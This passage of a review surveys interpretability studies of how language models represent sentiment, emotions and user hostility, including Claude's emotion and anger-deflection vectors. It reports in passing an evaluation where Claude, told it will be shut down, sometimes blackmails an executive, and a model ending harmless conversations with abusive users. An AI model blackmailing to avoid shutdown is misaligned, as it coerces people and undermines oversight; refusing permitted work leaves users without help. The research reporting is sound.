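The commas therefore mattered about as much as the words. The two separate effects also add up to their joint effect, which suggests that the commas' effect doesn't just duplicate the words' effect.

The researchers next put irrelevant text, such as a sentence about a red hat, after each preference. They then compared the effect of patching the full stop with the effect of patching the phrase before it. With no filler, patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase. This ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 filler tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22, so after about a sentence of filler, patching the full stop had the larger effect.

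The pattern held in real reviews. Tigges and colleagues took reviews with at least one comma that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Deleting the DAS sentiment direction from every token at every layer cut it to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Deleting random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. Deleting the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total loss. The logit gap, a more sensitive measure, fell by 18% when the direction was deleted at commas and by 71% when it was deleted at every token, so by that measure the commas' share was about a quarter. Replacing each comma's entire vector with an average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, so almost everything the commas contributed to this task lay along the sentiment direction.

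Suppose a user writes "You're useless." and then pastes two hundred lines of error messages. If a chat model works like Pythia, much of the insult's influence on the reply may pass through the full stop after "useless". A researcher who patches only the word "useless" could find a small effect and wrongly conclude that the model ignores the insult. The patch should also cover the punctuation, and perhaps the marker that ends the user's turn, which could plausibly play a similar role in chat models. Probes may also detect hostility better at a full stop than at the rude word.

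This extrapolation calls for caution because the longest filler was 22 tokens, while a pasted error log can run to thousands. The ratio also compares the full stop with the phrase, so it could rise even as their combined effect shrinks. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) later tested whether full stops and question marks are necessary and sufficient for a model's performance, but it tested individual marks only in GPT-2.

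### Which emotion does the writer of a story feel?

Sentiment is positive or negative, so it doesn't distinguish hostility from grief, fear or boredom, which are also negative. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied how models infer specific emotions in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They used ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These models were trained to follow requests, so they are closer to chat assistants than GPT-2 is.

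The stories came from crowd-enVENT, a dataset of 6,800 short descriptions of real events. Each writer described an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, such as anger, guilt or pride, and answered further questions by rating the event. The prompt showed a model two solved examples and a new story, followed by "Answer:". The researchers took whichever of the 13 possible labels had the highest logit as the model's answer.

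The task is hard even for human readers, who match the writer's own label about 50% of the time. The models matched it about 40% of the time or somewhat more, and guessing would give about 7%. Tak and colleagues analysed only the stories that a model got right, at least 2,700 per model. That is sensible for tracing how a model succeeds, but it favours stories whose emotion is plain, so a coldly polite insult might well have been excluded.

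Linear probes at the final colon improved up to the middle layers and then levelled off, at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. For the patching, the researchers ran the model on two stories with different emotions and copied activations at the colon from one run into the other, five neighbouring layers at a time. A patch succeeded if the model then gave the label of the story the activations came from.

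Copying the residual stream had no effect in early layers and worked well from the middle onwards. Success in late layers is expected because the vector there already contains the answer. Copying the outputs of separate components was more informative. Copying attention outputs worked only in a band of middle layers, around layers 9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B, and copying MLP outputs worked in slightly later layers. Tak and colleagues infer that attention in these middle layers moves emotional information from the story to the colon, where the MLPs process it further.

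Two other experiments support this. Zeroing the attention output of layer 10 caused a clear drop in accuracy, while removing attention in later layers made little difference. When the researchers kept the format but asked for the first word of the story instead of the emotion, the final layers mattered most, so the middle band isn't simply where the model handles every question in this format.

A successful patch at the colon after "Answer" could transfer either the emotion of the story or the label that the model is about to give. The two always match in this task, so the result doesn't show which one was transferred. The same problem arises at the colon after "Assistant", where a patch could transfer the planned tone of the reply.

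Keeman repeated much of this work in 2026 with six models (three base models and their instruction-tuned versions) and added 96 stories that contain no emotion words. In one about rage, papers lie scattered over a conference table after someone has discovered a falsified report. Probes separated these stories from neutral ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.999. On 24 neutral stories with equally vivid detail, the probes' mean score was only 0.04. Telling eight emotions apart was somewhat harder without emotion words, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with at least 0.999 for stories that named the emotion. Keeman wrote all 96 stories alone and did not have a panel of readers check them, but the results make it unlikely that the models only detect words like "furious".

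The knockout experiments suggest that emotion processing is localized in Llama 3.2 1B partly because the model is small. In the instruction-tuned version, removing the attention output of layer 9 cut accuracy by 52.5% on stories with emotion words and by 91.7% on stories without them. In the four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, removing a single layer's attention output cut accuracy by more than 20% in only one case. Similarly, Tak and colleagues had to patch several layers at once to transfer an emotion in larger models. If hostility is processed similarly, knocking out single layers of a large assistant will probably have no clear effect, even if the model uses information about hostility.

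Keeman claims that patches carry a signal that something is emotional, but not which emotion it is. Activations from a story that named one emotion "succeeded" in all 17 pairs when copied into a story that conveyed a different emotion without naming it. Copying between stories with the same emotion succeeded in 75 to 87.5% of cases, though with only eight pairs at the best layer. In Keeman's interpretation, the patch amplifies a general signal and the model then infers the right emotion from the text it is processing.

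But Keeman defines success in two incompatible ways. In the argument, a patch succeeds if the model names the emotion of the story that receives it. In the results chart, a patch succeeds if the answer moves towards the emotion of the story that supplied the activations. By the chart's definition, if patching from a rage story into a grief story succeeded every time, that would show that the patch does carry rage. The claim isn't safe to rely on until someone resolves this contradiction.

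Copying activations from an insulting message into a polite one might transfer only a signal that the message is emotionally charged. A study of hostility should rule this out, and a simple control is to copy activations from a message about a bereavement as well. If both patches change the reply in the same way, the effect isn't specific to hostility.

### Blame, guilt and anger

The part of Tak and colleagues' work closest to a user's anger at a model uses appraisal theory, a psychological theory in which emotions arise from judgements about an event, called appraisals. These include how pleasant the event was, whether it was predictable and who caused it. Someone who loses a job may feel sad, but is more likely to feel guilty if they believe it was their own fault and angry if they blame their manager.

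The writers in crowd-enVENT had rated such appraisals from 1 to 5. One appraisal, other-agency, measures how responsible someone else was. Anger stories typically combine high other-agency with low pleasantness, while guilt is associated with the writer's own responsibility. For each appraisal $a$, the researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the rating from the activations and used its weights $v_a$ as a direction.

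These directions overlap, so pushing along one would also move the others. To isolate an appraisal, Tak and colleagues removed everything in $v_a$ that a combination of the other appraisal directions could reproduce, and added what was left to the activations:

$$z_a = v_a - P_{-a}v_a, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \beta\,\frac{z_a}{\|z_a\|}$$

Here $P_{-a}v_a$ is the part of $v_a$ that the other appraisals' directions can reproduce, and $\beta$ sets the strength. A negative $\beta$ weakens the appraisal. For example, if other-agency has direction $(3, 4)$ and the only other appraisal has direction $(1, 0)$, the reproducible part is $(3, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0, 4)$. Adding a positive multiple of $(0, 4)$ raises the estimate of other-agency without changing the estimate of the other appraisal.

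In layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, raising other-agency made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it made "guilt" more common. Raising pleasantness produced more joy and pride, and lowering it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. The researchers also combined the two. Less pleasantness with more other-agency gave more anger. Less pleasantness with less other-agency gave more guilt and fear, and in the middle layers "anger" disappeared from the answers altogether. (Tak and colleagues introduce the method with a shift from sadness to guilt through greater responsibility of one's own, but the detailed results concern other-agency, pleasantness and predictability.)

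When applied in early layers instead, the same pushes sometimes changed the answers in ways that make no psychological sense, such as less joy after a push towards pleasantness. In late layers they had little effect.

These results show that directions for appraisals can control which emotion one small model names, but not that the model works out anger from blame. In crowd-enVENT, stories with high other-agency are often anger stories, and up to the middle layers the direction for other-agency resembles the direction for anger. The clean-up step removes the other appraisals from the push but leaves any overlap with the emotions. Part of the push may therefore make the label "anger" more likely directly, without any judgement about blame. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only correlate with emotions in the model, or even follow from them. One way to test this would be to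 remove the anger direction from the push as well and see whether "anger" still becomes more common.

If the appraisal account is right, the model should infer anger when a user writes "You broke my code again", because the user is describing something unpleasant and blaming the model for it. If the user writes "I broke my code again", the damage is the same but the user takes the blame, so the inferred emotion should shift towards guilt.

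The emotion predicted for the assistant depends on who caused the trouble. If the model represents the failure as its own fault, the theory predicts guilt, which would fit an apology. If its answer was correct and the user insults it anyway, the theory predicts anger. Threats may be different. One crowd-enVENT writer describes a housemate who "came at me with a knife". The event has the lowest rating for pleasantness and the highest for other-agency, a combination typical of anger, but the writer labeled it fear.

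Tak and colleagues didn't test any of this. Their stories are about events in people's lives, and nobody in them is angry with the model. A direction for other-agency learned from these stories might not apply when a user blames the model, because "other" in the stories means other than the writer. In a conversation, "other" could mean the model, from the user's point of view, or the user, from the assistant's. A researcher would have to check which of these the direction represents.

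The outputs measured in these experiments also differ from full replies. Tigges and colleagues measured a model's preference between a few possible next words, and Tak and colleagues measured a one-word label for somebody else's feelings. The parts of a model that recognise an emotion may differ from the circuits that produce emotional wording. A reply also runs to many tokens. Although each token depends on the ones before it, a patch that changes the first word from "Sorry" to "Sure" might leave the rest as civil as before.

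*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) later applied attribution patching, a fast approximation that estimates the effect of many patches at once, to emotional support conversations and negotiations. Attention outputs in layers 0 to 4 had the strongest positive influence on the desired behaviour, while late MLP outputs tended to work against it. The best layer and token position for intervening differed between the two kinds of conversation, and neither matched the middle layers that Tak and colleagues found for labelling emotions. Neither kind involves a user attacking the model, but the layers that matter when a model labels a stranger's anger may differ from those that set its tone towards an angry user.

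## Does the model keep the user's emotion apart from its own?

When an assistant replies to an angry user, the user's emotion and the emotion the reply expresses both matter. If a model represented only "anger in this conversation", it would use the same activations to recognise an angry user and to write an angry reply, so it would be hard to suppress one without losing the other. Psychologists make a similar distinction in people. De Vignemont and Singer (2006), cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), define empathy as sharing another person's feeling while being aware that the other person is its source. Without that awareness, the shared feeling is emotional contagion.

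Sofroniew and colleagues tested in detail whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps the user's emotion apart from its own. The model's "own" emotion here means the emotion concept active while it writes the assistant's words. The researchers don't claim that Claude feels anything.

### Making the emotion vectors

For each of the 171 emotion words, the researchers had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as an eviction notice or a plagiarism accusation, for a total of 205,200. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through behaviour, thoughts and dialogue. In one "angry" story, a neighbour's pine tree has fallen on the narrator's roof after three ignored requests to trim it, and the narrator breaks a mug in the sink.

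They then ran the model on the stories and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector $\tilde v_e$ is

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}, \qquad \tilde v_e = v_e - \sum_i (v_e \cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

Subtracting the average over all emotions removes what the stories have in common, such as being fiction. The $u_i$ are the main axes along which activations vary in emotionless dialogues about topics like code and history, with enough axes to cover half of the variance. Removing them makes the vectors less sensitive to non-emotional differences between texts. Most of the results below come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

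For *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude write a new set of stories from the same prompt and checked 300 of them by hand. All but two clearly conveyed the intended emotion, and none used the banned word. The vectors Hollowell extracted from Google's Gemma 2 27B were also organised mainly by how pleasant the emotions are. But this version of Gemma was a base model with no assistant role, so the replication doesn't address whether a model separates the user's emotion from the assistant's.

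The researchers sorted Claude's vectors into ten clusters, one of which Claude named "Hostile Anger". Its 25 words include "hostile", "contemptuous" and "scornful", which describe an attacker, but also "insulted" and "offended", which describe the target. "Vengeful", "vindictive" and "spiteful" are in a different cluster, with "proud" and "triumphant". So high activation across the Hostile Anger cluster shows that a text involves hostility or something close to it, but not who is attacking whom. The clusters are also unstable, since about a third of the emotions in Hollowell's replication changed cluster when the algorithm started from a different random seed.

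### From the end of the user's message to the Assistant colon

A sad message usually gets a sympathetic and rather sad reply, so most emotional messages can't show whether a vector represents the user's emotion or the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, the user complains, "Your last response was completely unhelpful". In another, the user feels nervous about AI, and in a third, the user has chest pains but isn't worried. Every prompt ends by asking what the assistant thinks.

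The researchers measured how active the emotion vectors were at the full stop near the end of the user's message and again at the Assistant colon. The two sets of values were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). In all eight cases the "loving" vector was considerably more active at the colon than in the user's message, including in the complaint case, where Claude's reply began "I appreciate you being direct with me."

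The researchers also had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the vectors' activations over them. Activations at the colon predicted these averages better (r = 0.87) than activations at the user's full stop did (r = 0.59). The activations at the colon therefore seem to reflect the emotional tone of the coming reply more than the user's mood.

There are several reasons to treat these correlations as rough. Only one of the eight prompts criticises the assistant, and it contains no insult. The three numbers are also hard to reconcile. If they all came from the same measurements, correlations of 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the remaining one to

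$$0.11 \times 0.87 + \sqrt{(1-0.11^2)(1-0.87^2)} \approx 0.59$$

That is exactly the reported value, but reaching the limit would require the reply's values to be a perfect weighted sum of the values at the full stop and the colon, which is very unlikely with real activations. The researchers probably calculated the 0.11 over a different set of emotions, in which case it isn't directly comparable with the other two numbers.

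Another problem is that a vector can be more active on an assistant's words than on a user's, whatever the conversation is about. If "loving" is high at every colon and in every reply, that alone raises the correlation between them. Hollowell found large baseline differences like this in Gemma. The raw values didn't pick out the intended emotion in any of 12 emotional scenarios, but after Hollowell subtracted each vector's average, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 every time. Hollowell chose this correction after the original test had failed, and so treats the result only as a clue. A stricter test for Claude would check, one emotion at a time, whether the prompts with high values at the colon also have high values in the reply.

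Activations on the user's words also don't always represent the user's emotion. In one prompt, the user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even on the user's cheerful words. The user isn't terrified, so the vector must reflect the danger of the situation. Likewise, an anger vector that is active on a user's message may reflect something other than the user's anger.

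### Vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker

A stronger test needs conversations in which the two speakers' emotions vary independently. In natural conversations they are correlated. For example, an angry customer often gets an apologetic reply, so averaging the activations on the assistant's words would mix the user's anger with the assistant's regret.

Sofroniew and colleagues dealt with this by having a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. An angry person might talk to a joyful AI in one dialogue and a melancholy AI in another, so the AI's emotions should roughly average out across all the dialogues with an angry person. They could then extract four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose words the activations came from.

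| | Activations on the human's words | Activations on the assistant's words |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

Claude's emotion vectors group by whether the emotion belongs to the present speaker or the other speaker. The vector for an angry human on the human's words closely resembles the vector for an angry assistant on the assistant's words. The two other-speaker vectors, for the human's anger on the assistant's words and the assistant's anger on the human's words, also resemble each other. Present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion are nearly at right angles. If Claude had one representation for the user's emotions and another for the assistant's, the vectors for the human's anger would be similar on both speakers' words, and so would those for the assistant's.

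Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the angle alone shows only that the vectors differ. Two separate sets of other-speaker vectors, one from the human's words and one from the assistant's, came out alike, which is evidence that they are more than noise. The relations between emotions are also similar in both kinds of vector. For example, if anger and frustration are close together among the present-speaker vectors, they tend to be close among the other-speaker vectors too.

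Claude seems to keep the two emotions apart according to whose turn it is to speak. While Claude processes a furious user's message, the present-speaker vector for anger should be active. Once the calm reply starts, the other-speaker vector should represent the user's anger, and the present-speaker vector should represent calm. A monitor that used a single anger vector throughout the conversation would measure the user's anger during the user's message and the assistant's anger during the reply.

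The researchers got very similar vectors when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and again when they presented the dialogues as stories told by the assistant, so the pattern isn't specific to assistants. They found no vector reserved for the user or for the assistant, although they can't rule out that one exists. They think Claude learned these representations mostly from human writing in its pretraining data, before it was trained to act as an assistant.

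The vectors from the original stories are closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones. On the 12 emotional prompts the researchers used to check their vectors, the story-based and present-speaker values agreed fairly well (an average R² of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less well for "calm" and "loving". This makes the result about the unhelpful response less certain, because the main change at the colon was a rise in the story-based "loving" vector, and the present-speaker version might not have risen in the same way.

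The other-speaker vectors may also include a reaction to the other person. The present-speaker vectors most similar to the other-speaker vector for anger were "sorry" (a cosine of 0.36), "guilty" and "docile". Emotional contagion would make "angry" or "furious" the closest match. Across emotions, the vector for an agitated other speaker tended to resemble vectors for calmer emotions in the present speaker, and vice versa (r = −0.47). Pleasantness showed no such relationship (r = 0.07).

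Other pairings are harder to interpret. The closest matches to a happy other speaker included "disgusted" and "horrified", and the closest to a nervous one were "impatient" and "grumpy". The model that wrote the dialogues may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a believable pair, which could explain some of the pairings. For example, an apologetic AI facing an angry person is easier to write than a jubilant one. The similarities alone don't show that the vectors affect replies, but steering Claude with the vector for an angry other speaker made it apologise.

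An other-speaker vector for anger isn't yet a vector for hostility. The dialogues used the same 100 topics as the stories, so the angry person may be furious about a towed car or a rejected manuscript but polite to the AI. To separate anger from hostility, a researcher would need dialogues in which the person is equally angry, but sometimes at the AI and sometimes at someone else.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

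Claude's emotion vectors were active where an emotion was relevant to the current or upcoming words, and often inactive elsewhere. None of them persisted the way a person's anger at an insult may last for an hour, even while they talk about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to train a probe that could identify a character's emotion at any point in a conversation, including when the character didn't express it.

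They generated five kinds of conversation, each with an introduction that described how one character felt. They trained a single probe on all five kinds together, then tested whether it could identify that emotion from the activations on the character's words. There were 15 emotions to choose from, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out examples |
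|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about characters with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's different emotion | 82.6% |

Despite these accuracies, the researchers doubted that the probe had found a lasting state. When they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, its activations were very low, and the passages where it was most active had little recognisable emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated conversations.

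The table supports their suspicion. A probe for what a character feels should do at least as well when the character shows the feeling as when the character doesn't. This probe did worse when the character showed the feeling than in three of the four conditions where the character didn't show it. The low figure for neutral topics may explain why. For those conversations, the researchers added only a new introduction to existing neutral dialogues, so the character's words couldn't contain any trace of the emotion. In the other four conditions, a model that had been told the emotion wrote the character's words, and it may have left subtle clues. The probe could have reached even 38.6% without the model keeping a lasting state, because the introduction stated the emotion and attention could have carried it forward.

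The same conversations did yield vectors for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker doesn't express. The anger vector is relevant when a user insults the model. Sofroniew and colleagues don't interpret these vectors as hidden feelings that last through the conversation.

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, gave emotional Reddit-style posts to two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, and had them write replies of up to 512 tokens. Given the activations at one token of the reply and that token's position, a probe could still detect the emotion of the original post hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable the longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. Yet another model classified only 18% of Qwen's replies to angry posts as angry, and 16% of LLaMA's.

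Information about the user's anger can last much longer than any sign of anger in the reply, but it may simply come from the reply's wording. Zhang and Zhong connect the long-lasting signal to the calming or sympathetic tone that assistants keep up with upset users, and a probe could learn that several paragraphs of reassurance usually follow an angry post. Placing the same reply after a neutral post would test this. If the probe still detected anger, it would be responding to the wording rather than to stored information about the user's emotion.

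The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, regard the lack of a lasting state as a reason not to speak of emotions at all. They argue that a human emotion changes attention, decisions and motivation together for as long as an episode lasts. Fear, for instance, narrows attention to the threat. In their view, Claude's vectors are better described as representations of what emotion words mean, because the vectors affect the output as any other feature of the context does. Sofroniew and colleagues had already suggested that persistence may be the wrong test for a model that can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to.

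Goldenberg and Gross are right that Anthropic's study doesn't show that an insult reorganises how Claude processes what comes next. They also say that Claude's attention doesn't narrow, but nobody has tested this. A model's sequence of computations is fixed, but the amount of attention each token receives depends on the activations, so an insult could in principle change how attention is distributed. Calling the result an emotion doesn't affect whether a hostile message leads to a hostile reply.

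### How attention could recall an earlier insult

A model doesn't need a lasting state to respond to an insult from several paragraphs ago. For every token, each attention head computes a key, which determines how easily later tokens can find it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The model stores both in what engineers call the key-value cache. At a later token the head computes a query $q$, compares it with the stored keys $k_s$, and adds up the values in proportion to how well they match (leaving out a scaling factor):

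$$a_s = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_s}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_s a_s\,\text{value}_s$$

Suppose a user writes "You're useless." and then pastes 50 tokens of code. The value vector at the full stop has a component of 2 along the other-speaker anger direction, and those at the code tokens have none. At the Assistant colon, the head's attention score is 4 for the full stop and 0 for each code token. The full stop then receives $e^4/(e^4+50)$, or 52%, of the attention, and the head adds about 1.04 along the anger direction. If the score for the full stop drops to 0 later, when the model is fixing a loop, the head adds only about 0.04.

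In this example, a probe would find no anger at the code tokens but a good deal at the colon. The result at the code tokens therefore wouldn't show that the model had lost the information about the insult. How much of that information the model retrieves also depends on the text in between. With 500 tokens of code and the same scores, the full stop would get only 10% of the attention.

Sofroniew and colleagues observed something like this recall in 16 short scenarios. Each scenario gave two people different emotions, such as an angry person and a calm friend, and then mentioned both again. When a word such as "her" referred back to the calm friend, activation of the "calm" vector was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while activation of the "angry" vector stayed low. The model had linked each emotion to the right person and retrieved it when that person was mentioned again.

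Researchers are still studying how models make such links. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that a model attaches the same abstract tag to a name and to whatever belongs with it, and later looks for the matching tag. In support, swapping the positions of two stored attributes didn't change which name each one went with. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found, across nine models, that retrieval by position in a list works well near the beginning and end of the context but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models also rely on other cues. If the same applies to emotions, a model could have more trouble tracking who was angry in a long conversation with several people than in a short exchange with one user.

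Even a perfect link between "angry" and "the user" would not show whom the user is angry at. Hollowell notes that a single emotion vector does not encode which character an emotion is directed at. Combinations of vectors or the key-value cache may encode this, but neither Hollowell's method nor the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues would detect it there.

The best evidence that attention retrieves earlier emotional cues comes from smaller open models. In *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made 600 pairs of sentences that differ only in an emotional cue, such as "you blamed me" and "you praised me", and end just before the emotion word. They patched one attention head at a time to see which heads changed the predicted emotion. They then narrowed the selection, favouring heads that focused on meaningful words in dialogue, and kept 4 heads in Gemma3-4B,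 10 in Qwen3-4B and 20 in LLaMA3-8B, out of hundreds in each model.

They then strengthened these heads' attention to the words the heads already attended to most, and asked the models to identify emotions in long dialogues where the important cue could come many turns earlier. Scores are F1 averaged over ten emotions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Unchanged | Selected heads strengthened | Random heads from the same layers strengthened |
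|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 52.3 | 59.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3 | 58.0 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 60.3 | 63.2 | 56.2 |

The comparison with random heads rules out the explanation that sharper attention helps whichever heads it is applied to. The selected heads also attended to emotion words more than random heads did, although in Gemma's late layers the difference was modest (1.58 against 1.37 times the words' share of the text). But Tang and colleagues asked the models directly to name an emotion. A model fixing code for an angry user is not asked to do this, and may not use these heads at all.

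A researcher could test the recall account by blocking the reply's attention to the insult while leaving the rest of the conversation visible. If the reply then resembled one to a neutral user, attention to the insult's tokens would be necessary for its effect. Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment can also collect at later punctuation, so the researcher would have to block attention to that punctuation too, or replace its keys and values with ones from a run without the insult.

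## What changes inside a model when the user insults it?

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in the appendix of the emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues. They sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 nine messages attacking it and 24 others for comparison. While Claude replied to the attacks, its ordinary anger vector stayed inactive. A different vector became active, one for anger that a situation implies but the speaker doesn't express.

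### Vectors for unexpressed anger

To make these "deflection" vectors, the researchers generated dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and shows another. An introduction states the real feeling and the reason for hiding it. In one dialogue, Cameron is desperate after just losing a promotion to a less experienced colleague, but calmly tells another coworker that the colleague is a good fit. The researchers paired each of 15 real emotions with 14 displayed emotions and generated 100 dialogues per pair, for a total of 21,000.

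The anger-deflection vector is the average activation on the speaker's words in the 1,400 dialogues with hidden anger, minus the average over all 15 hidden emotions. It then went through the same clean-up as the ordinary emotion vectors. Because the displayed emotion varies, most of its influence should average out. A little remains, since a speaker who hides anger never displays anger. If the activations are a simple sum of a part $t$ for the real emotion and a part $d$ for the displayed one, the vector before the clean-up is

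$$v = (t_{\text{anger}} - \bar t\,) - \tfrac{1}{14}\,(d_{\text{anger}} - \bar d\,)$$

where the bars are averages over the 15 emotions. The second term makes the vector slightly less active wherever a speaker shows anger openly. It's probably too small to explain the results below, but it pushes in their direction.

In ordinary documents, the anger-deflection vector was active where people say "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in situations that might well make them angry. It had very little in common with the ordinary anger vector and was closer to the vectors for "docile" and "hurt", states that people might plausibly show in place of anger. To test whether it was just a vector for docility, the researchers removed its components along the axes that account for 99% of the variation among the ordinary emotion vectors. About 80% of its length remained, and what remained was still active where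 people leave anger unexpressed.

### Attacks, injustice and praise

The 33 test messages fall into five groups.

| Group | Messages | Example | Anger deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the AI | 9 | "You ruined my entire project with your terrible advice." | Active on Claude's turn |
| Injustice to others | 8 | A scammer took an 89-year-old grandmother's life savings | Inactive on both turns |
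| Calm remarks | 6 | "I'm making soup for dinner tonight." | Inactive after removing the ordinary emotions |
| Neutral facts | 5 | "Cats are mammals. Correct?" | Inactive after removing the ordinary emotions |
| Praise for the AI | 5 | "You're the best assistant I've ever had." | Active on some messages |

Claude replied very calmly to the attacks. When a message described injustice, Claude expressed its negative reaction openly, and the deflection vector stayed inactive. So the vector doesn't activate for every message that would make a person angry.

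The nine attacks are unusual examples of hostility. One politely tells Claude that a better model will replace it, which is not an insult. None contains a real task, such as broken code to fix. Six end by asking for Claude's reaction, for example "Does that bother you?" A calm answer to that question is a denial of being upset, and the deflection vectors come from dialogues that contain many such denials. The result might be weaker for a user who swears at Claude and then asks for help with code.

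The ordinary anger vector is close to the vector for the present speaker's anger, so its inactivity during the reply suggests that Claude isn't preparing an angry answer. To find out whether Claude represents the user as angry, researchers would need to measure the other-speaker anger vector on the same nine messages.

### Is Claude hiding its anger?

Sofroniew and colleagues think the vector represents deflection rather than anger that Claude is concealing.

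Part of their evidence comes from steering. In one test, David is furious about his wife's infidelity and a friend offers to help. Without steering, David says he's so angry he could kill her. With the anger-deflection vector added, he says "I'm just so hurt" and no longer mentions anger. With the ordinary anger vector subtracted, he says he is very happy. The effect of deflection is plainer with fear. A man whose creditor has threatened to kill him normally admits he's afraid, but with the fear-deflection vector added he says "I'm not afraid. I'm a man."

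This doesn't rule out hidden anger, because people who hide their anger also deny it. A second test is more informative. Claude plays an AI assistant at a fictional company and learns from emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude sometimes blackmails the executive. If the anger-deflection vector represented concealed anger, steering strongly with it should make blackmail more common, but steering with deflection vectors had modest or insignificant effects. This is evidence against hidden anger, but it isn't decisive, because even the ordinary anger vector increased blackmail only up to a point.

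The anger-deflection vector was also active while Claude wrote a politely worded blackmail email, and while it worked on a programming task whose tests it suspected were faulty. Nobody insulted Claude in either case, so the vector would be a poor detector of hostile users.

Praise is a problem for both interpretations, because "You are a good AI" doesn't imply anger, whether hidden or merely unexpressed. Sofroniew and colleagues don't explain the result, but they suspect that some unwanted influence survived the clean-up. One possible explanation is that the vector responds to any personal remark about the assistant, since the attacks and the praise are the only groups in the table in which the user talks about Claude. Neutral remarks such as "You can answer in several languages" would test this. If the vector is active on them too, the experiment has little to do with anger.

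### A polite request that activates the anger vector

Claude's ordinary anger vector becomes active in some conversations with polite users. In one, a user asks how to "maximize engagement" among a mobile game's players who are 18 to 29 years old, have lower incomes and spend heavily on chance-based features. The anger vector was active throughout Claude's reasoning, as it noted that the request was concerning and listed ways the features could exploit vulnerable people. Activation was somewhat lower in the refusal and much lower when Claude offered other help.

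The researchers found this conversation by ranking transcripts from over 6,000 test scenarios by each vector's activation and reading the top 50. The example therefore shows that a polite harmful request can activate the anger vector, but not how often this happens. The model's reasoning also discusses exploitation explicitly, and the vector may be responding to that text. But the anger vector was also active in transcripts from Claude's training when the model refused harmful requests, including a request for features designed to exploit children's brain development.

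Another part of the study allows a less selective comparison. The researchers asked Claude how it would feel about each of 64 activities and measured how active the "hostile" vector was on the words describing each one. Their figures average 0.018 for the eight unsafe activities, such as helping someone stalk an ex-partner, and −0.010 for the eight neutral ones, such as formatting tables. The average is 0.009 for the four activities that involve a slight to Claude: criticism, doubts about its competence, an unfavourable comparison with another AI, and treatment as a mere tool. So the vector is about twice as active for harm to others as for slights to Claude. Some of that gap may come from vocabulary, since the unsafe activities include words such as "harass" and "attack". Claude was also reading about criticism rather than receiving it.

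These results suggest that a monitor based on Claude's anger vector could miss insults to the model and flag polite requests for something harmful. They also suggest that hostility and harmful intent need separate directions, even if both can make a model stop helping.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent a request's harmfulness along a different direction in their activations from the one that makes them refuse. Researchers had often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing how the model represents the instruction's harmfulness. The paper also found that a model may refuse a request that it internally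 represents as harmless. *HARC* (2026) likewise treats harmfulness and refusal as separable, and reports that jailbreaks work by suppressing both before the reply begins.

A model that ends a conversation with an abusive user may be refusing without representing anything as harmful. In the repeated-abuse study, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half of its conversations, although every task was harmless. The insults may have increased activation along the refusal direction while activation along the harmfulness direction stayed low. Alternatively, the model may have represented the abuse itself as harmful, which would increase activation along both. Nobody has measured these directions in that setting, though it would be easy to do with open models. Without that measurement, a researcher who builds a hostility direction from conversations that models ended could find the refusal direction instead.

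### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

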